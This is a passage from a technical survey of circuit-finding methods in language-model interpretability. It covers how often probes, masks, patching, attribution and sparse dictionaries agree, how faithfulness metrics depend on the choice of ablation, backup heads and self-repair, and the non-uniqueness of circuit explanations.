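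The table below applies both accounts to each pair of the five families. The third column lists errors that could lead both methods to give positive results when the claim is false. The fourth column gives a rival explanation of the first method's result, which a positive result from the second method would rule out or weaken. The two methods in every pair also share the network, and usually the prompts.

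| First method | Second method | Errors they can share | Rival explanation that the second removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Mask | Labels, if the mask is trained to preserve the probe's score | The behaviour does not need the component where the property is decodable |
| Probe | Activation patching | Labels, if they also determine the input pairs or the patched direction | The information is present but later layers do not use it |
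| Probe | Attribution | Labels, if the gradient is taken along the probe's direction | The output does not respond to small changes in these activations |
| Probe | Dictionary features | Labels, if researchers use them to select the features | The probe pieced the property together from many weak cues |
| Mask | Activation patching | Stand-in values or corrupted inputs; outcome measure | Rounding the gates, or the training of the mask, left an unimportant component in the circuit |
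| Mask | Attribution | Stand-in values; reliance on gradients | The selection depends on the mask's random start or sparsity penalty |
| Mask | Dictionary features | Dictionary errors, if the gates are on the features | The component is in the circuit for another job, such as tracking grammar |
| Attribution | Activation patching | Corrupted inputs and outcome measure; attribution often approximates patching | The straight-line estimate was wrong |
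| Attribution | Dictionary features | Dictionary errors, if the scores are for features | The score comes from some other information in the same activation |
| Activation patching | Dictionary features | Corrupted inputs; dictionary errors, if the features are then patched | The patch changed much else besides the named property |

In the rows that end with dictionary features, the researcher has to find a feature with the right description, then patch or ablate that feature alone and see whether the effect remains. Otherwise the feature might be active without doing anything, like the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small.

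Attribution patching followed by activation patching on the same inputs is the closest to running one test twice, because the first method estimates the effect that the second measures. If the two agree, the estimate was accurate, but both scores could still come from a poor choice of corrupted prompt. Once a researcher has measured the effect by patching, an estimate of it adds no further evidence, although running the estimate first may save a great deal of computing.

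A probe followed by patching is usually more informative, because the most common alternative explanation for a probe's success is that the information is present but the model does not use it, and patching tests whether it does. The two methods are less independent if researchers patch along the direction the probe found. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, for instance, most of the effect came from the fitting procedure. Patching the whole activation from another prompt avoids that error but also changes other information. Researchers can then use a dictionary feature to narrow down what mattered, if they choose the feature without using the probe's labels.

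The table does not give likelihood ratios, and two methods with few entries in the third column may still fail together for unforeseen reasons. Measuring the overlap between methods helps somewhat, but high overlap can come from shared errors as well as from both methods being correct. Changing methods also cannot rule out a rival explanation that comes from the prompts. If every sentence in a test set puts the repeated name directly after the semicolon, a head that attends to whatever follows a semicolon could look like one that detects repeated names. A probe, a mask and a patching experiment might all support the wrong description, but a second set of sentences with the names in other places would expose the mistake.

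## How far circuit-finding methods agree in practice

A circuit-finding method selects a set of components or connections, so researchers can run two methods on the same model and task and count the selections they share. The count means little until researchers know how many matches to expect by chance and how many the methods would produce on unrelated tasks.

### Measuring overlap

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete lists of scores. Researchers rank all $n$ components by each method and compute

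$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s two ranks, assuming no ties. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The Jaccard index looks only at the components that each method selected:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common. Two circuits of equal size that share half their components score ⅓.

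If two methods each pick 10% of the components at random, any given component has a 1% chance of being in both circuits and a 19% chance of being in at least one. The expected Jaccard index is then about 0.01/0.19, or 0.05. If each method picks a fraction $p$ of the components, the expected index is about $p/(2-p)$.

This chance level is too low if both methods favour the same type of component. Llama-3.2-3B, a language model from Meta, has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 70 components. Suppose two circuits each contain all 28 MLP blocks and 42 heads picked at random. On average they share the 28 blocks and 42²/672 = 2.6 heads, which gives an index of 30.6/109.4 = 0.28, more than five times the usual chance level, although the methods agree on the heads only by chance. In general, if the circuits contain $a_t$ and $b_t$ components of type $t$, out of $n_t$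 in the model, the expected number in common is $\sum_t a_t b_t / n_t$.

Unequal circuit sizes lower the overlap score. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 1,000 can't score above 0.01, even if the larger contains the smaller.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists face a similar problem when they measure personality. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and tabulating the correlations between all the measures. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gives the example of measuring schoolchildren's self-esteem, self-disclosure and locus of control by questionnaire, teacher ratings and parent ratings. The correlations fall into four groups:

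| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Same trait** | Reliability of the measure; should be the highest | Should be high |
| **Different traits** | Should be lower; a high value suggests that the method itself affects the scores | Should be the lowest |

In Trochim's example, questionnaire scores and teachers' ratings of locus of control correlated at 0.46. Teachers' ratings of different traits correlated more strongly with each other, perhaps because a teacher's overall impression of a child affected every rating.

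So agreement between two methods on the components for a task is not enough, because both methods may select those same components for every other task. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about that task. Trochim adds that the matrix takes judgement to interpret and doesn't yield a single validity score.

### Two attribution methods on six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) collected most of the data needed for such a matrix, with tasks as the traits. They studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions.

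The two methods were EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Both multiply activation differences by gradients, but RelP modifies how the gradient passes back through the network, for example by treating the attention weights as constants.

Each task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. The procedure was repeated with single MLP neurons as the units.

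| Jaccard index | Same task, two methods | Two tasks, EAP-IG | Two tasks, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.23 | 0.56 | about 0.38 |
| MLP neurons | 0.16 | Near zero for most pairs | Near zero for most pairs |

For circuits of equal size, an index of 0.23 means that they share 37% of their components, and 0.56 means 72%. At the level of heads and MLP blocks, changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, although the task should matter more. The mean rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.36. The correlation was higher in the two Llama models, at 0.39 to 0.61, but the two methods' circuits still overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.45.

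The overlaps between tasks' neuron circuits are in the expected order. An index of 0.16 is low in absolute terms but far above chance. The average EAP-IG circuit in Gemma 2 2B had 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, and two random circuits of that size would score about 0.005. Only the two ARC sets had neuron circuits that overlapped much, as we would expect of nearly identical tasks.

### How much of the overlap comes from MLP blocks

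Both methods select far more MLP blocks than their numbers in the model would suggest. The published circuit sizes are detailed enough to estimate a chance level for circuits with the same mix of types. The table does this for EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks:

| Model | MLP blocks in the average circuit | Heads in the average circuit | Overlap expected from this mix | Actual overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
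| Gemma 2 2B | 22 of 26 | 2 of 208 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 22 of 26 | 0 of 208 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 of 28 | 38 of 672 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 22 of 28 | 38 of 672 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33 of 36 | 65 of 1,152 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Picking the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks at random would give an average overlap of about 0.39, so the mix of types accounts for most of the 0.56. The same calculation gives about 0.14 for RelP circuits of two tasks, and about 0.19 for the two methods on one task. Correcting for chance makes agreement between the methods look worse, because their overlap of 0.23 is only slightly above the chance level, while each method's circuits for different tasks still overlap well above it.

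The correction takes the mix of component types as given. If the MLP blocks are important for these tasks, two methods that both select many of them agree on something true, though not specific to any one task.

### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Li and Subramani also tested the circuits by ablation. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop after ablating the other five tasks' circuits. They used zero ablation in the main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation:

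| Specificity gap, in percentage points | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, zero ablation | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Neurons, mean ablation | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. This is partly a floor effect, because removing most of a model's MLP blocks probably ruins its performance on almost anything, so the damage can't differ much between circuits.

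To check that the circuits mattered at all, they compared each with a random set of components from outside it, containing the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. On average, ablating the EAP-IG circuits removed 56% more of the model's original accuracy than ablating these controls, and ablating the RelP circuits removed 11% more. But a circuit with 22 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks leaves only four for the control, so an exact match is impossible. The 56% may therefore overstate how much the choice of components mattered.

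Neuron circuits are specific, but they leave out most of what the method selects on any one example. The neurons in a task's EAP-IG circuit made up a median of 3.9% of a single example's selection, versus 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of dictionary features behaved much like neuron circuits. For the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from example to example.

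These results are good reason not to treat a list of heads and MLP blocks from EAP-IG or RelP as *the* mechanism of a task. A component that appears in the circuits of all six tasks is weak evidence about any one task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits under EAP-IG, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

The model may still have task-specific mechanisms. Networks may also reuse general-purpose components, so a large overlap between tasks can be real. But reuse can't explain the low agreement between methods, because two accurate methods would both find the reused components. Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods estimate different quantities. RelP takes its gradient at the corrupted input and so approximates denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients over a path between the inputs. Both are attribution methods, so the comparison can't show how well either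 would agree with exact patching or a learned mask.

### Repeating the same method

Two methods can't be expected to agree closely if each gives different results on new data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits on a new sample from the same distribution of prompts. A variant called CEAP was at least as stable in the paper's tests, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so pooling templates can mix several circuits.

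Better estimates of each effect would not remove all the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) calculated exact causal effects in GPT-2 small and found that they also varied from one input to the next. Because the methods average over a finite sample and then apply a cut-off, small changes in score produce different lists of edges. The Jaccard index counts the loss of a marginal edge as heavily as the loss of the most important one. An index weighted by importance might show that the most important edges stay the same.

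### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

When two methods disagree, a natural next step is to compare how well their circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. The usual measure, faithfulness, is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their indirect-object circuit.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept that circuit and changed the test:

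| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of averages | Lower, clearly so only for whole components |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more sentences | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage, instead of dividing one average by another | Higher |

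Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections and distinguishing between token positions, the combination that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described, gave a median score well over 100%.

The last change in the table is only in how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Neither figure shows that the circuit is far from the full model on both prompts.

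The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Positions are the same in every input, so swapping in activations from another input leaves the information intact, and the connection can be left out.

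Earlier researchers scored three circuit-finding methods, based on patching, a learned mask and gradients, against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and all three fell short. Miller and colleagues applied all three to connections and scored them against the circuit that is correct when activations are swapped. Each method then recovered the circuit perfectly. In this case, most of the apparent failure came from a mismatch between what each method measured and what the test measured. However, the network was tiny, and perfect agreement is much harder to reach in a trained language model.

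Later work found similar sensitivity on a larger scale. *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven choices in the analysis of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, and 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. The mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.14 and the median was 0.04, compared with about 0.003 for random circuits of the median size. Some of this disagreement comes from size alone, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and a third had only 10.

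The choices of ablation and corrupted input together explained 79% of the variation in circuit size, but the choice of faithfulness measure most affected conclusions about which layers mattered and how widely the behaviour was spread. Holding that measure constant reduced the share of conflicting conclusions from 73% to 59%, while holding any other single choice constant, including the ablation, reduced it by about three percentage points at most.

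Researchers also have to decide what counts as part of the circuit during the test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only the connections a method selected with keeping every outgoing connection of the components involved. The second option raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it let through many connections the method had rejected.

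### Masks compared with patching and attribution

The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests a learned mask (uniform gradient sampling), exact patching of every edge, and attribution under the same conditions. The first column of results below shows how well each method ranked the edges of a planted circuit. The other columns show how far the behaviour of each method's circuits was from the full model's, averaged over a range of circuit sizes.

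| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, path of inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
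| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The mask performs as well as EAP-IG on the indirect-object task but worse on multiple choice. It uses so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run it only on the smaller models.

Exact patching did worse than random scores on the planted circuit, so it is not a reliable standard for judging the other methods. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it because it is slow. It also measures the effect of removing one edge at a time, which may not predict what happens when researchers remove thousands together. Although a patching result settles a dispute about the effect of one edge, as an earlier section argued, it does not settle which circuit is best.

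Two methods can get similar scores but find different edges. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in the benchmark's best attribution methods with RelP and found that RelP worked well for edges in Llama 3.1. Yet RelP and EAP-IG produced very different circuits in Li and Subramani's experiments.

Some researchers combine the methods. Arad and colleagues describe an entry to their 2025 competition that used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a learned mask, then averaged the result with three kinds of attribution score. On a measure that rewards edges for helping the model reach the right answer, the combination scored 2.43 for GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. A score above 1 means that the circuits typically favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so it doesn't indicate a more accurate explanation.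 The combination and EAP-IG both scored 0.03 on distance from the model's behaviour, where GPT-2 small left almost no room for improvement. A mask that starts from attribution scores is also a poor check on them, because it may inherit their errors.

### Graphs of dictionary features

Researchers can also build circuits from dictionary features, but two dictionaries trained on the same activations may contain different features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained dictionaries from several random starts and measured the share of features that recurred. That share was about 64% with 64 features active at a time, 56% with 128, and near zero with 256.

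*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a large stable group of features and a smaller unstable one across several models and layers, and longer training did not remove the unstable group. The near-zero result shows that a large stable group does not appear at every level of sparsity. Stability is still a useful check because it sharply distinguished dictionaries for a trained GPT-2 from dictionaries for a random one, which Heap and colleagues' description scores often did not.

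Links between features are another source of instability. An attribution graph uses gradients to estimate how much each feature affects the features in the next layer. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined graphs for top-$k$ autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ strongest features. The usual graph treats this selection as fixed under an intervention, but in five public pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed the next layer's selection in 74 to 89% of cases.

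Li's alternative, the margin graph, predicts every feature's new score and then selects the top $k$ again. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in predicting the next layer's features from 0.74 to 0.12, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But the margin graph was worse than the usual graph at predicting the model's behaviour. When Li wrote the predicted features back into the model, the mean error in predicting its preference between verb forms was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

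Li also compared graphs from dictionaries with different random starts, writing each direction in one dictionary as a combination of directions from the other. These combinations reproduced 85% of a graph's total squared weight when they could use all the second dictionary's features, but only 47% when they could use only those selected for its graph. Adding the tenth of the unselected features closest to the cut-off recovered 73% of the loss. Much of the disagreement between such graphs thus comes from features that narrowly missed selection, and researchers who compare only the selected features will underestimate how much the dictionaries have in common.

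### Different circuits may both be right

Two circuits with low overlap may both be correct, because a network can have several routes to the same answer and each method may keep a different one. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this happened in their study, where 75 circuits for one copying task differed in structure but appeared to carry out the same computation. A low Jaccard index can't show whether both circuits work or one is a mistake, so researchers need to test the circuits' behaviour as well as count their shared edges.

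## Redundant pathways and explanations that are not unique

If a network has two routes to the same answer, interpretability methods can disagree about a component although none of them has made an error. A network with two internal signals, $a$ and $b$, is enough to see how. Its output is on if either signal is on:

$$y = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

In the clean run both signals are 1, so $y = 1$. In the corrupted run both are 0, so $y = 0$.

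### A small network with two sufficient causes

Setting $a$ to 0 in the clean run (noising) doesn't change the output, because $b$ is still on. Setting $a$ to 1 in the corrupted run (denoising) restores the output completely. A researcher who ran only the noising experiment might call $a$ irrelevant, while one who ran only the denoising experiment might call it the whole mechanism.

Gradients split in the same way. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is 0 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Attribution patching therefore gives $a$ a score of 0 or 1, depending on the run in which researchers take the gradient. Both scores are exact, because $y$ changes in a straight line with $a$ as long as $b$ stays fixed. Integrated gradients moves both signals together from 0 to 1 and averages the gradient on the way:

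$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

By symmetry, $b$ also scores ½. The two scores add up to the change in the output, but neither patching experiment has an effect of ½.

A mask trained on the clean run, with the corrupted values as stand-ins, can keep $a$ alone or $b$ alone. Either choice reproduces the output, and keeping both costs more in sparsity penalty. The starting values of the gates settle which signal survives. With gates $m_a$ and $m_b$, the training objective is

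$$(1-m_a)(1-m_b) + \lambda(m_a + m_b)$$

Each gate opens more slowly the further the other one is open, so any initial gap between them widens. The gate that starts slightly ahead ends at 1 and the other ends at 0.

A probe can read $a$ perfectly from the activations, whether or not the output depends on it. A sparse autoencoder may merge $a$ and $b$ into one feature. If the two signals are always on together in its training data, one feature pointing along both has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, while two separate features have a total strength of 2. The merged feature reconstructs the activations equally well at a lower penalty. Subtracting the merged feature turns off both signals, so this ablation does change the output.

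Now replace the formula with $y = ab$, which is on only if both signals are on. The patching results and the gradients swap places:

| Method | "$a$ or $b$" | "$a$ and $b$" |
|---|---|---|
| Noising $a$ | No effect | Output falls from 1 to 0 |
| Denoising $a$ | Output rises from 0 to 1 | No effect |
| Gradient for $a$, clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient for $a$, corrupted run | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for $a$ | ½ | ½ |
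| Smallest sufficient mask | $a$ or $b$, arbitrarily | Both |
| Probe for $a$ | Perfect | Perfect |
| Dictionary | May merge the signals | May merge the signals |

Integrated gradients, the probe and the dictionary give the same results for both networks, so agreement among the three does not distinguish "or" from "and". Researchers can distinguish them with noising and denoising, but only if they run both and expect the results to differ.

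Philosophers call the "or" case overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. Removing one cause at a time then makes every cause look unimportant.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small behaves partly like a logical "or". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablated its three main name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

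Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. For example, we can give the "or" network a third signal, $c$, that is on in the clean run but never affects the output. In that run, $b$ and $c$ have the same activation, and both have a gradient and an ablation effect of zero. The difference appears only after we remove $a$, because ablating $b$ then turns the output off, while ablating $c$ still does nothing.

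The method starts with a set of components that the researcher already considers important, and ranks every other component by how much its ablation effect grows once that set is removed. In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% figure to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

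This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads that changed. A more independent check supports the ranking. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell sharply.

### Self-repair in other models

Backups occur in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind on 1,209 prompts whose completion is a fact, such as the sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute.

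For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break something downstream. Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally reduce the leading token's logit, reduced it less once that token had lost support. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

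Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla shows self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

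Part of this repair is a side effect of the ablation and involves no backup. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the final residual stream to a standard size. A head that pushes towards the right token usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this accounts for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. For one head of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, ablation increased the rescaling 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text and 100% of the time when they replaced it with zeros.

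The name "backup" may also be misleading. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2 small's backup heads sometimes move names in the intact model on more general text. The backup heads also began moving names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One speculative explanation is that many heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that it is done.

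### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to compensate were already active. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true. In each one, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed the signal in these core neurons by degrees, on a scale $\lambda$ where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for the true and false versions of a statement, and −1 is the value for the opposite version. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

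$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core neurons in the normal run and opposes them less when they are weakened. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

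But a backup can also produce a straight line. In the "or" network, switching off $b$ lowers the output by $1-a$, which is zero when $a$ is fully on and grows linearly as $a$ fades, even though $b$ never opposes anything. The better evidence for counterweights is that some components pushed against the right answer before any intervention. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the normal run and reached +3.9 as the core signal weakened and then reversed. Ahmad and colleagues chose components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other components.

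This disagreement affects what a circuit diagram should contain. A component that always opposes the name movers belongs in a description of the normal run, while one that does nothing until they fail belongs only in a description of what the model would do without them. On either account, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest and partial repair rarely hides them. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be missed, as are any whose loss the model repairs completely.

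### Identifiability and equivalence classes

Suppose a researcher asks which circuit in the "or" network produces the output. The answer is *identifiable* if enough evidence would single it out. When several answers fit the evidence equally well, they form an equivalence class, and more evidence of the same kind won't separate them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this precise. A researcher has to choose a set of admissible explanations, a set of questions that the explanation should answer about the network, and a measure of error $D$. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the questions $q$:

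$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

The problem is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest score. Otherwise, the explanations tied for the lowest score form the equivalence class.

Suppose both signals in the "or" network, $a$ and $b$, copy an input that is on with probability $p$. A circuit can keep neither signal, only $a$, only $b$ or both, and everything outside the circuit is set to 0. If we judge circuits only by their outputs on ordinary inputs, the empty circuit is wrong with probability $p$ and the other three are always right, so the equivalence class is {$a$}, {$b$} and {$a$, $b$}. A paper that reports only {$a$} and another that reports only {$b$} have each chosen arbitrarily from this class.

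### An exhaustive search in toy networks

Real networks have too many possible circuits to check them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or", which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They looked for explanations in both of the usual orders, either finding a circuit and then interpreting it, or choosing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

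One approach is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. A study that did this ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. It then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values matched the neuron's activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

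The other order starts with an algorithm and then looks for neurons that might carry it out. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "at least one input is on, and not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They searched for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each algorithm, and tested every match by swapping the neurons' values between inputs, as Sutter and colleagues did. They found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

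As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation. These are undercounts because, for larger networks, the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components.

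The raw numbers overstate the problem. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so a circuit and a slightly larger version of it count as two, just as {$a$} and {$a$, $b$} do in the "or" network. The circuit test also checked only outputs on ordinary inputs, which is the weakest kind of test. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they held up under interventions, and the search counted a match only if no other match extended it.

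It is unclear whether large language models have the same problem. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many more tasks, which may reduce the number further, but they are also much larger, which may increase it. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and is larger than the logic-gate network.

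### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D ... A B C". The tokens were unrelated words, and the conditions differed only in how frequent those words were in the training data, with four frequency bands and a mixed control. The researchers ran ACDC, the patching method that prunes a network edge by edge, on three fresh samples of prompts for each condition, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in all.

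Low-frequency circuits were larger in every model except the smallest, which may suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands, but the difference was small and comparable to the variation between repeated runs of ACDC.

To find out whether the differences mattered, they took the core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. If those edges did something special for their own band, they should raise accuracy there more than on the other bands:

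| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The gain carried over almost completely, and an equal number of random edges added at most 0.03. Edges found in at least three conditions also closed nearly all of the gap between the core and a full circuit in the four larger models. Once those edges were included, the edges from a single condition added almost nothing, just as $b$ adds nothing when $a$ is already on.

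A failure to find specialised circuits is little evidence that they are absent if the procedure could never find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore tested their procedure on small transformers trained on a task with two known routes. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating attention heads damaged the copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. The circuit-finding procedure also separated the routes. Circuits found for the same route in repeated runs had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits from different routes, and edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

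They also swapped the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. But the swaps worked best in the later layers, where the activation probably already contains the answer, so they are weak evidence of how the model found it.

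"Interchangeable" is also a little too strong for whole circuits. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two low-frequency bands got 92% on high-frequency prompts, but circuits from the two high-frequency bands got only 72% on low-frequency prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the low-frequency circuits being larger. Repeating the experiment with subject–verb agreement supports their explanation, because the low-frequency circuits for that task were not consistently larger and the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models. Edges specific to one band still transferred almost completely in that task.

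In the copying task, a circuit's own band kept a small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage vanished under zero ablation, but zero ablation left the three largest models with almost no accuracy, so an advantage could hardly have appeared in them. The study also treats an edge as the same at every token position, so the transfer test could not detect two bands using the same edge at different positions. The two-route models are tiny and artificial, and real models may switch between mechanisms in subtler ways.

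The results could arise because ACDC is unstable, because several small circuits are each sufficient, or because the model contains independent parallel routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues think their data directly support only the first two explanations. Testing for parallel routes would require ablating several of the circuits at once, as Gong and colleagues did with the name movers and their backups.

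### Fewer explanations or better questions

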